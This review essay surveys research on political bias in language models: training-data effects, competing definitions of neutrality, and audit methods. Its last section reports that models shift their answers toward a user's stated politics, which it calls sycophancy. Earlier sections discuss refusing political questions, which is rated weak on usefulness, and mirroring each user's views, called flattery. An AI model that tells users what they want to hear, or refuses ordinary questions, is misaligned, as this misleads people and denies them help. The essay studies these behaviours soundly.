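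The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to get. The left tends to favour four of the policies (a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy), and the right tends to favour the other four (free markets, spending restraint, law and order, and restricted migration). Suppose a corpus scores +0.5 on each of the left's policies and −0.5 on each of the right's, while a model scores +0.1 and −0.1. Their correlation is 1, even though the model is much closer to neutral than the corpus. Any other corpus that leans left on all eight issues would also correlate strongly with that model, even if the model had not been trained on it.

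The stances in the four pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon2 would probably match Olmo 3's data about as well as its own. The result shows that the models and the data lean the same way, but it is weaker evidence that a particular corpus produced a particular model's views. A harder test would be to reword the policies so that a positive score always meant a left-wing stance, and then check whether each model leans furthest left on the issues where its data does. There are hints that it might, since law and order has the weakest stance in most of the training sets and is also the issue on which the models take the weakest stance.

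Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't show how much a model would change if its training data changed. Measuring that requires an experiment that alters the data.

### Training models on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two 2019 models that are tiny by current standards, separately on each of six text collections. The collections were similar in size, with one each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets, and the same three from Reddit. They removed posts that a hate speech detector flagged, because they wanted to study the effect of ordinary partisan text.

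To measure the effect, they used the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news moved it by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

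Feng and colleagues recognise that the quiz is a crude measure, and they also tested how the shifts affected the model's performance. They trained five versions of RoBERTa, the original and four partisan ones, to detect hate speech and misinformation. All five learned these tasks from the same examples, so any systematic difference between them should come from the partisan text.

Overall, the versions detected hate speech about equally well, but their performance varied with the group targeted. The table gives their scores for five of the ten groups in the study.

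| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text were better at spotting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues report that the right-leaning versions tended to do better for dominant groups such as men and white people. These figures only partly support this, because the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored worst of the four on hate speech against men. Most of the gaps between versions are only one or two points.

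When detecting misinformation, the versions trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and missed more falsehoods from outlets such as CNN and *The New York Times*. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. For example, both right-leaning versions accepted an article that repeated a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime, while both left-leaning versions accepted an article with a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water bills in Flint, Michigan. The correct labels came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so readers who think PolitiFact is partisan will trust these results less.

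RoBERTa's overall accuracy on this task fell after partisan training, from 88.8% to 88.6% and 87.8% for the left-leaning versions and 86.5% and 86.0% for the right-leaning ones. Combining the partisan models' judgements raised accuracy to 90.9%. The combination also beat each individual version on both hate speech tests, by one to two points.

This is the most direct evidence that a mix of viewpoints makes a system more accurate, and it makes sense that models with different weaknesses would correct one another's mistakes. However, combining models often helps even when they were all trained on the same text. Feng and colleagues compared their combination only with single models, so some of the gain may be unrelated to politics. They also combined separately trained models, and their result may not apply to a single model trained on both left and right text. That model might learn to detect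 both sides' falsehoods, or it might learn an average of the two and miss some of each.

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment, from partisan pretraining to errors in detection, on a large current model. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) aligned two newer and larger models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with chosen ideologies, but used preference pairs in post-training rather than partisan pretraining. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) used the same collection of fact-checked statements to test whether models judge truth better when given the speaker's party. This information did not seem to help much, but that result has little bearing on the effects of partisan training.

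### Pretraining or post-training?

Companies can change post-training far more cheaply than pretraining, so it matters which one produces a political slant. Lerner and Yvon (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* that political unfairness comes from pretraining.

They use perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. If a model gives a text of L tokens the probability P, the perplexity is P^(−1/L). For example, if the model gives each token in a sentence a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens each time.

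Lerner and Yvon tested ten models, five base models and their post-trained versions, on party manifestos, debates in national parliaments and speeches in the European Parliament, in 37 languages altogether. For the manifestos, they ranked five party families by how well each model predicted their texts, using a per-character version of the measure. Scores could range from 0, for a family that always came last, to 4, for one that always came first. Across ten languages, social democratic parties scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8.

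Across the full ranking, the split is mostly between the traditional large parties and the rest, rather than between left and right. Conservative parties scored between 2.4 and 3.1, well ahead of liberal parties and of socialist parties further to the left. In the European Parliament, the models predicted the main centre-left and centre-right groups about equally well and did worse on the Greens, the liberals and the radical left.

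Post-training hardly altered this pattern. Across the groups in the European Parliament, the perplexities of the base models and their post-trained versions correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. Perplexity is good evidence of which parties' language a model knows well, but it gives little evidence of which parties the model favours. A model can predict a social democrat's speech easily and still write a better attack on it than a defence. Unfamiliarity still matters in practice, because the models also tended to translate the speeches of the less predictable parties worse. A nationalist politician could reasonably call that unfair even if the model never expressed an opinion.

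In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a different kind of bias, favoritism toward particular countries, and attributed it mainly to post-training. They wrote short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down the other's aircraft for entering its airspace, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. They then swapped the countries' roles to distinguish favoritism toward a country from judgments of its actions. They compared base and post-trained versions of seven models from seven companies.

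Most of the base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China before post-training, but afterwards the odds that it would side with China were about 18 to 1. Post-training moved six of the seven model families in the direction one would expect from the maker's country, with Western models moving against China and most Chinese ones towards it. But seven families are too few to rule out coincidence, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

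Bladon and Bent say they can't rule out that a base model also has preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Their results concern countries, not left-right politics, but they count against the simple theory that a model inherits its loyalties from its corpus. Qwen's base model showed no loyalty to China, even though it was trained largely on Chinese text.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued them in whatever voice the opening suggested. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people", and that Trump's presidency was a disaster for the environment. When a sentence began with the name of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank,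 the model used the foundation's language. The post-trained model responded to the political openings with balanced summaries.

Tam also compared the models' internal numerical values. In earlier work, she had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's values that separates Republican from Democratic text. The base model's scores along that direction for the 84 sentences covered a range more than four times as wide as the post-trained model's. The direction was still present after post-training, and artificially strengthening it could still make the model write more partisan text. She concludes that post-training stops the model's knowledge of partisanship from affecting its answers but leaves the knowledge intact. Because she found the direction in the post-trained model, the base model's scores may not measure partisanship as accurately, but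 the difference in the two models' writing is clear without them.

On this account, asking for a base model's political opinion is misleading because the model can produce many, in proportions that presumably depend on the corpus and the prompt. Post-training selects one manner of answering. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) show how quickly this can happen. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on one of two sets of example answers, and at regular intervals asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested subjects. The two sets were WildChat, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, which consists of synthetic tasks and answers.

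Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed that probability but made answers in favour of immigration 15 points more likely. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the chatbot in the WildChat conversations, which often declined to take sides. So the political tendencies of one company's model can pass to another's through example answers, much as Qwen's preferences could pass to Olmo 3.

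Training on preference pairs usually changed the models' views less, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to take similar stances. When the two answers took clearly different stances, this stage did change the models' views. This matters for Brookings' proposal to recruit raters from across the political spectrum, because if both answers lean the same way, conservative and liberal raters can only choose between two versions of the same opinion.

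Two further findings make it hard to attribute the whole lean to one stage of training. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo, and found that post-training had a small or moderate effect on most political questions but reversed the lean on a few, such as one about stay-at-home parenting. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the positions of parties in the German Bundestag, and found that larger models leaned more strongly towards left-wing parties. Models of different sizes in the same family often learn from much the same text, so the proportions in the corpus can't be the only cause. Larger models may pick up subtler patterns from the text or respond differently to post-training.

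Olmo 3 is the only model in the audit by Ceron and colleagues with public data from every training stage. Its base model leans in the same direction as the finished model, though less consistently, so post-training can't be the only source of the lean. But while the pretraining and post-training data both lean left, the post-training data does so by a larger ratio, and its example answers express a significantly stronger stance on five of the eight policies. Olmo 3 might well have much the same politics if it were trained on balanced web pages and the same example answers.

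### What would a balanced corpus be?

The simplest proposal is to train on equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. The Dolma sample had 12,790 left-leaning documents and 4,644 right-leaning ones, so a developer could balance it by deleting nearly two-thirds of the left-leaning documents or by using each right-leaning one nearly three times.

Deleting left-leaning pages to balance the training data would also remove some professional reporting, including facts that have nothing to do with party politics. Repeating right-leaning pages would give the model more copies of the same blogs, but not the conservative writing it lacks from a wider range of good sources. Licensing the archives of conservative newspapers and magazines would do more to fix that, but it would cost more.

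A developer trying to balance a corpus would also depend on the classifier's accuracy. One model from the revised audit finds 51% of left-leaning articles and 73% of right-leaning ones. In a corpus with 100 of each, it would count 51 left-leaning and 73 right-leaning articles, and a developer who trusted those counts would add left-leaning text to a corpus that was already balanced. Equal totals would not produce balance on each issue either. Dolma leans strongly left on the environment but is close to even on migration, so a single correction for the whole corpus would leave the environmental text tilted left and could tilt the migration text to the right.

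The idea of equal shares also presupposes two sides. Lerner and Yvon's Portuguese data covers nine parties, and giving each a ninth of the political text would overrepresent the smallest. Ceron and colleagues reject equal balance as a goal because giving every opinion equal room would mean including defenses of Nazism. Supporters of balance can reply that they only want to balance the ordinary left and right, but someone would then have to decide which opinions are ordinary, and that decision is political.

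Matching the training data to the population's views seems more democratic. If 30% of people hold a view, 30% of the text on the subject would support it. Surveys could supply the figures for well-known issues, but not for the thousands of smaller questions a corpus touches on. It is also unclear which population should count. An English corpus includes pages from the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, and a view that is moderate in one country can be radical in another. Many people also have no firm opinion on most issues and write very little about them.

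Votes are easier to count than opinions, and they have some legitimacy. In the United States, where the two main parties usually win similar shares, weighting a corpus by votes would give each party a similar amount of text. Elsewhere, it would give small parties very little text, and the models in Lerner and Yvon's study already predict and translate those parties' language worst. The weights would also be out of date after every election. More fundamentally, people vote for a party for many reasons, and someone who votes for a conservative candidate may not agree with everything on a conservative blog.

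None of these three standards takes account of whether the text is true. Where the evidence clearly favours one side, equal numbers of documents would create false balance by presenting the two positions as equally supported. A developer could instead weight pages by the quality of their evidence. This is the best standard for factual questions, such as whether crime rose last year, but it can't determine how much text should support a right to abortion, because evidence alone doesn't settle that. It also might not produce a neutral model. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found a left lean even in reward models trained to prefer true statements. People will also distrust the corpus if they suspect that the judges of evidence are partisan.

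A model needs enough good text from each significant political tradition to explain its views as an intelligent supporter would, translate its speeches properly and recognise falsehoods on every side. A large corpus could meet these minimums with very unequal shares, so it may be a mistake to look for the right ratio. The developer would then use post-training to set how the model answers. This approach is consistent with what Tam found, and it avoids the need to filter for balance, which Feng and colleagues warn can become censorship and exclude people from political life. But if the unequal shares still influence the model's answers in ways that post-training fails to cover, the larger side keeps an advantage that users can't see.

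Ceron and colleagues would prefer developers to document what their corpora contain, so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to its data. Documentation would be more useful if someone also trained the same model from scratch on several ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text, gave every version the same post-training, and compared the answers. This experiment is still missing, but Li and colleagues did something very similar when they varied the share of 4chan text in billion-parameter models, so a university laboratory could easily afford it at that size.

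## Can political neutrality be defined?

Political neutrality can be defined in several workable ways, but the same answer can be neutral under one definition and not under another. A developer who wants to train or test a model for neutrality has to choose a definition first. That choice is partly political, because it determines whose views count and what treating them equally means.

### Six definitions and one question

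A chatbot that declines to say whether abortion should be legal expresses no opinion, but it doesn't help the person who asked. Refusing can also favour whichever side is already winning. Where abortion is banned, supporters of the ban lose nothing if nobody discusses it. Fisher and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that refusals can also create a slant if a model refuses only one side's requests.

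A developer could instead require one paragraph of equal length for each side. This is easy to check, but word counts don't measure the quality of the arguments, and a model could put a strong case for abortion rights next to a weak one against them. The rule also assumes there are two sides. A survey question from the Pew Research Center offers four answers: legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most and illegal in all. With only two paragraphs, the same paragraph has to cover both people who would allow abortion with some limits and people who would never restrict it.

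Another option is to match public opinion, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls distributional pluralism. If 60% of a population wanted abortion to be legal, the model would argue for legal abortion in 60 conversations out of 100 and against it in the other 40. That would be useful for simulating a survey, but someone who asked once would get a one-sided answer, with the side chosen by chance. As with training data, the developer also has to choose whose opinions to match.

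Some definitions call a model neutral if it helps opposing sides equally well, for example when one user wants an essay in favour of legal abortion and another wants an essay against it. AI companies use versions of this test in their own evaluations. It suits drafting and research, but it doesn't settle what neutrality means when a model answers a political question itself. A model that always answers "yes" to "Should abortion be legal?" and "no" to "Should abortion be banned?" is consistent but has taken a side. Fair pairs are also hard to write when the requests are angry, because people disagree about which insults to each side are equally bad.

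Under Overton pluralism, a neutral answer covers every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. On abortion, the answer might have to include the views that it should never be restricted, that it should be allowed up to some week of pregnancy, that it should be allowed only after rape or to save the woman's life, and that it should never be allowed.

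In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) score an answer by the share of reasonable views on a question that it represents. To identify those views, they asked 1,208 Americans to write their opinions on three questions each, from a pool of 60, and to vote on one another's statements. They then grouped people who voted alike. Participants also rated how well answers from eight models represented their own perspective, and an answer covered a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

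On gun control, they found six views. Suppose an answer represents only the people who want stricter laws (61% of participants) and the people with one kind of mixed position (5%). It covers two of the six views, so it scores 0.33. If each view counts in proportion to its popularity, the same answer scores 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39 across all the questions. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. When views were weighted by popularity, the models averaged 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 that a model would get for satisfying only the largest group on each question. So the models often failed to satisfy the largest group, and they weren't simply siding with it.

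Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with ratings of partisan slant that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had collected from the public. Models with better coverage tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. The comparison includes only seven models, so this could easily be chance. Still, the two measures could plausibly differ, because a bland, centrist answer on abortion may not strike anyone as partisan but can leave out most of what people think.

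A model can raise its coverage by listing as many views as possible, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of the listed views that people actually support or consider defensible. If people hold five views on abortion, and an answer lists eight views, including four of those five, its coverage is 4/5 and its validity is 4/8. Both figures depend on who drew up the list of five. Coverage also falls once the user has revealed a belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), so a model that passes the test when given only the question may fail when the user mentions being a Catholic who opposes abortion.

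Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy tells editors to describe the significant views in reliable published sources, in proportion to their prominence there, and not to state opinions as facts. Editors can therefore write that the Catholic Church considers abortion gravely wrong, but not that the Church is right. Because the weight of each view depends on publications, a view that is common in churches but rare in journals and newspapers may get less room than its supporters expect. They will then argue about which sources are reliable. Editors also have to decide which views are too marginal to mention. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chatbot faces the same problem on a larger scale because it has to respond to whatever people ask.

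### Intentions, procedures and effects

Philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Part of the difficulty is that "neutral" can describe an intention, a procedure or an effect. An intention is neutral if policymakers don't aim to help any side. A procedure is neutral if its justification uses no contested moral values and relies at most on ideas such as consistency. An effect is neutral if the policy doesn't make any side stronger or weaker.

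The American philosopher John Rawls defended neutrality of intention. In a passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, he describes a state that does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a whole outlook on life and morality, such as a religion. He didn't claim that his theory was neutral in procedure, since it rests on moral values, or in effect, since any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier than others. In *Justice As Fairness* (1985), he explains that he wanted a public idea of justice that depends as little as possible on controversial philosophy and religion.

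A chatbot built on this principle would discuss abortion using reasons that citizens of any faith could share, such as women's equality or respect for human life. It would leave out the religious reasons that many opponents of abortion care about most, and they could fairly complain that it misrepresented them. Rawls accepts in *Public Reason Revisited* that people who want fundamental questions decided by the whole truth, as they see it, will reject his approach.

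Michael Sandel's 1994 review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* raises a related objection, using slavery as an example. In the 1850s, Senator Stephen Douglas wanted national politics to set aside the morality of slavery for the sake of peace. Sandel asks how Rawls can oppose slavery without relying on the kind of moral view he wants to keep out of politics. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may object to a calm summary of both sides much as abolitionists objected to Douglas's position.

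*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) defends a stricter idea of neutrality from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. For Raz, you are neutral in the main sense only if you could affect both parties' fortunes, you help or hinder them equally, and you do so because the effect will be equal. If the effect is equal by accident, he calls it "by-product neutrality".

Raz gives the example of Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay has no ties to either country, but it could sell a commodity that only one of them lacks. Most people would say Uruguay breaks its neutrality if it starts selling during the war. But if withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay also breaks its neutrality by not selling. The verdict depends on the baseline for comparison, and Raz thinks "there are always different base lines leading to conflicting judgments" and no rational way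 to choose between them.

A chatbot can face the same difficulty. Suppose it was trained on more good writing for one side of the abortion debate than for the other, as the audits of training data suggest is possible. If it puts the same effort into an essay for each side, one essay will be better. If it puts more effort into the weaker essay, the two may be equally good, but it will have given one side more help. Raz's argument gives no reason to call one of these approaches neutral and the other biased.

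Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), argues that neutral intentions are too easy to have and neutral effects too hard to achieve. A government might make one church official only because it expects this to strengthen the state's authority, without any opinion on whether the church's teachings are true. Its intention would be neutral, but the policy plainly favours one church. Almost no policy has neutral effects, since even free speech puts dull and unpopular movements at a disadvantage.

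Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state gives each side, not how well each side then does. If a town opens its field to any team sport, it treats softball players and cricketers equally, even if it has too few cricketers for a match. This seems a good fit for chatbots, because a company can control the help its chatbot offers but not how people react to it. Patten describes three ways for a state to treat people neutrally, and each has a rough equivalent in how a chatbot could handle abortion. The state can stay out of the matter, as a chatbot does when it declines to discuss the topic. It can provide what everyone needs, such as a fire service, as a chatbot does when it explains the current law to anyone who asks. It can also give each group its own facilities, as a chatbot does when it helps campaigners on both sides write their leaflets.

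Neutrality of effect also conflicts with informing users. Stray and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they argue that nobody can fully achieve it. They say every response to a political question takes some position. A middle answer is the position of moderates, silence helps the stronger side, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. They also argue that nobody could confirm a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the developer's true intentions are hidden. Their technical reasons are that the people who produce training data and rate answers have biases, and that a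 model's output is partly random, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

Iwasa supports the claim about middle answers with arithmetic that can easily be adapted to abortion law. If one citizen wants no legal abortion and another wants it to be legal up to week 24, a limit of 12 weeks is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants exactly 12 weeks, that limit gives them all they want, and no number is equally far from 0, 12 and 24. Iwasa notes that an absurd figure such as 1,000 would be almost equally far from everyone, but nobody would want it. A chatbot that refuses all political questions is neutral in much the same way, because it treats all sides alike but gives nobody the answer they want.

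Some of these premises support the claim that neutrality is impossible less well than others. If nobody can verify neutrality, then nobody can be sure of having achieved it, but it could still be possible. The technical premises describe how developers build models today, and they rule out perfect neutrality more clearly than approximate neutrality. The point about silence matters only if neutrality means equal effects.

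Patten gives a good answer to the premise about tolerance and civility when he observes that people often have partisan or self-interested reasons for staying neutral. For example, the United States would still be neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway if it stayed out to please Sweden. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

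The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that every answer takes a position. This is convincing when a chatbot gives its own opinion, even a moderate one, but less so when it reports other people's opinions, because a description of three positions on abortion isn't a fourth position on the same scale. But the developer still has to decide which positions to describe and how, and I see no way to do that without favouring somebody.

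Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for approximate neutrality, citing Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa reads Raz as denying that anyone can even approximate neutrality, and Wall writes in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz thought a liberal state shouldn't try to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues' reading of Raz may be compatible with Iwasa's. Once people agree on a baseline, an answer can be closer to neutral or further from it, but Raz's doubt is about the choice of baseline. Developers who claim approximate neutrality should therefore say which baseline they are using.

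### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques. Some apply to a single answer (the output level), some to a model's behaviour across all its conversations (the system level), and one to all the models on the market (the ecosystem level). They rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (people's freedom to get the information they choose).

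| Technique | Level | What it involves | Rated weak on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Output | Declining to answer | Usefulness, agency |
| Avoidance | Output | Giving related facts without answering | Clarity, agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | Output | Presenting all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Output | Giving a biased answer and labelling it as biased | Safety, fairness |
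| Uniform neutrality | System | Responding the same way whoever asks and whichever side the question concerns | Agency |
| Reflective neutrality | System | Mirroring each user's own politics | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | System | Publishing the model's leanings and their likely sources | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Ecosystem | Offering many models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

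The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. In them, every technique that does well on user agency does badly on safety, and vice versa. Some of the techniques also stretch the word "neutral". Under reflective neutrality, an opponent of abortion gets a chatbot that opposes abortion and a supporter gets one that supports it, which most people would call flattery. Avoidance can mislead more subtly. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share, the user may take that figure as a recommendation.

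Fisher and colleagues also checked which techniques several models from 2024 and early 2025 used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. The researchers also asked the models about statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to which they wanted a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of these. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o assigned them and human checkers agreed with only 75% of a sample. But the result raises a problem for any definition of neutrality, because developers also need to decide which questions it applies to.

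### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by how people who disagree react to it. They base this definition on the purpose of neutrality. Mediators stay neutral so that both sides will trust them, and the researchers think it is better for opponents to share a source of information than for each side to have its own.

Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that answer y to question x receives from each side. The first step is to discard any answer that has a better alternative, meaning one that gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

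y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

The researchers call this maximum equal approval. If the frontier has no breaks, and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does, the two sides' approval is equal at exactly one point on the frontier. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers and choose the best of those.

The researchers tested the definition on 20 contested American issues. For each issue, they used one survey question to divide people into sides. On abortion, one side thinks it should be legal in all or most cases, and the other thinks it should be illegal in all or most cases. They adapted ten questions per issue, mostly from Reddit posts, ranging in tone from neutral to angry. Five models gave their default answers: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. The researchers also instructed GPT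 to write three answers, two arguing for opposite sides and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing remark on the trade-offs.

The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated every answer on seven statements, giving 208,152 ratings in total. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counted as 0, a neutral rating as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating fell between neutral and agreement, not that 68% of people approved.

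| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Grok's default answer has as small a gap as GPT's balanced answer, but both sides prefer the balanced answer, so Grok's is eliminated at the first step. All four GPT answers remain. The conservative and liberal answers each score highest with their own side, and GPT's default answer gets more approval from liberals than the balanced answer does. The balanced answer has the smallest gap of the four, so it is the neutral one.

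These scores are averages over all the issues, but Stray and colleagues applied the rule to each issue separately. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, GPT's and Gemini's default answers on three each, and Claude's on two. Grok's leanings partly cancelled out in the average, because its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion and affirmative action and with conservatives on deportation and taxes on the wealthy. The other four models' default answers were more popular with liberals on average, though most defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech.

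On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On average, each side's approval was only 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for the answer that argued for that side. Answers to angry questions got lower approval than answers to neutral questions.

Dividing people by issue rather than by party seems to have been a good choice, because most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative positions, and views on labour unions and the death penalty only weakly followed the left–right divide.

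### Objections to equal approval

People can approve of a false answer. Stray and colleagues reply that their questions are about values, such as whether to tax carbon, not facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect each side to mark down the other's misleading claims, which would make answers more accurate, but they leave testing this to future studies. Approval ratings might catch errors that one side notices. But if an answer gets the yearly number of abortions wrong and neither side knows the right figure, the ratings won't reveal the mistake.

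An answer could also please both sides while leaving out a minority that neither cares about. The definition protects a small side, because its approval counts as much as the large side's, but not a small group within a side, whose ratings barely affect the average. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the positions with a method that guarantees a place to any like-minded group of at least n/k people, where n is the number of people and k is the number of positions. If an answer has room for five positions, a group needs a fifth of the population to be guaranteed a place. A view with 5% support is guaranteed one only if there is room for 20.

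The coverage score from Poole-Dayan and colleagues gives small groups much more weight, because the 5% with a mixed view on guns count as much as the 61% who want stricter laws. But adding another view to an answer never lowers the score, even if the answer becomes tedious or other readers like it less. Approval scores can fall in these cases.

Two groups may be too few to represent people's views. The definition can be extended to more groups by measuring imbalance differently, but the study tested only two. It put people who would ban all abortions in the same group as people who would allow some exceptions. Nobody knows yet whether one answer could satisfy three or four groups as well as the balanced answer satisfied two.

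Some critics object to treating both sides equally because doing so can preserve the stronger side's advantage. Stray and colleagues answer that people often disagree about which side is weaker. In the abortion debate, for example, one side speaks for women who can't get care and the other for the unborn.

The hardest cases are users who don't want to hear from the other side. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the answer that argued their case. On cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The balanced answers had the same structure on every issue, so the researchers attribute the lower approval to the mere presence of the opposing view.

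In reply, Stray and colleagues can point out that such losses are unusual and that strong dislike of balance is rare. Only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were very low, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. On average, people rated the balanced answer as almost as fair as the one that took their side. These findings are less reassuring on abortion, where many people want neutrality most. Abortion also exposes a weakness in the definition. If one side objects much more strongly to hearing its opponents, an answer that both sides approve of equally has to give that side more room. A movement that taught its supporters to reject any answer that mentioned the other side could, in principle, shift the neutral point in its own favour.

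## How is political slant measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Current tests can show that most chatbots lean left on American political questions when users reveal nothing about themselves. They are far less reliable for measuring how strong the lean is or which developer's model leans most. Much of the disagreement between tests arises because researchers give models different tasks. Some ask a model to pick from fixed answers, some ask it to explain an issue freely, and others ask it to help two users who want opposite things.

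### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a quiz written for people. The Political Compass, which Feng and colleagues used to track the effect of partisan training, offers four answers to each of its 62 statements. Quizzes take little effort to run, anyone can repeat them, and nobody has to judge the answers.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the Compass, a shorter quiz from the Pew Research Center and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. The survey questions are especially useful because Pew knows how Democrats and Republicans answered them. For each question, the researchers measured how far the model's answers were from each party's using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least shifting needed to turn one spread of answers into another.

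Suppose a question has four answers ordered from left to right, and a model always picks the first. If Democrats split 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% across the answers, 20% of them would have to move one step to match the model and 10% would have to move two, so their average distance from the model is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 steps. If Republicans split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, their average distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5 steps. The model is closer to Democrats on this question.

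All six models were closer to Democrats on a modest majority of the questions, 57% to 63%. The share was 75% to 82% on the 293 questions where the parties differed most. The models also scored left of center on both quizzes.

The researchers added one sentence to the prompt in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose by only 10 to 17 points.

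Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models treat the user as someone on the left by default. When asked to describe the person asking, the models named a researcher, a pollster or an academic in 94% of answers. They chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time when asked which answer that person wanted to hear. Introducing the user as a university researcher barely changed the results, as one would expect if the models already treated the user as one. On this view, a quiz partly measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

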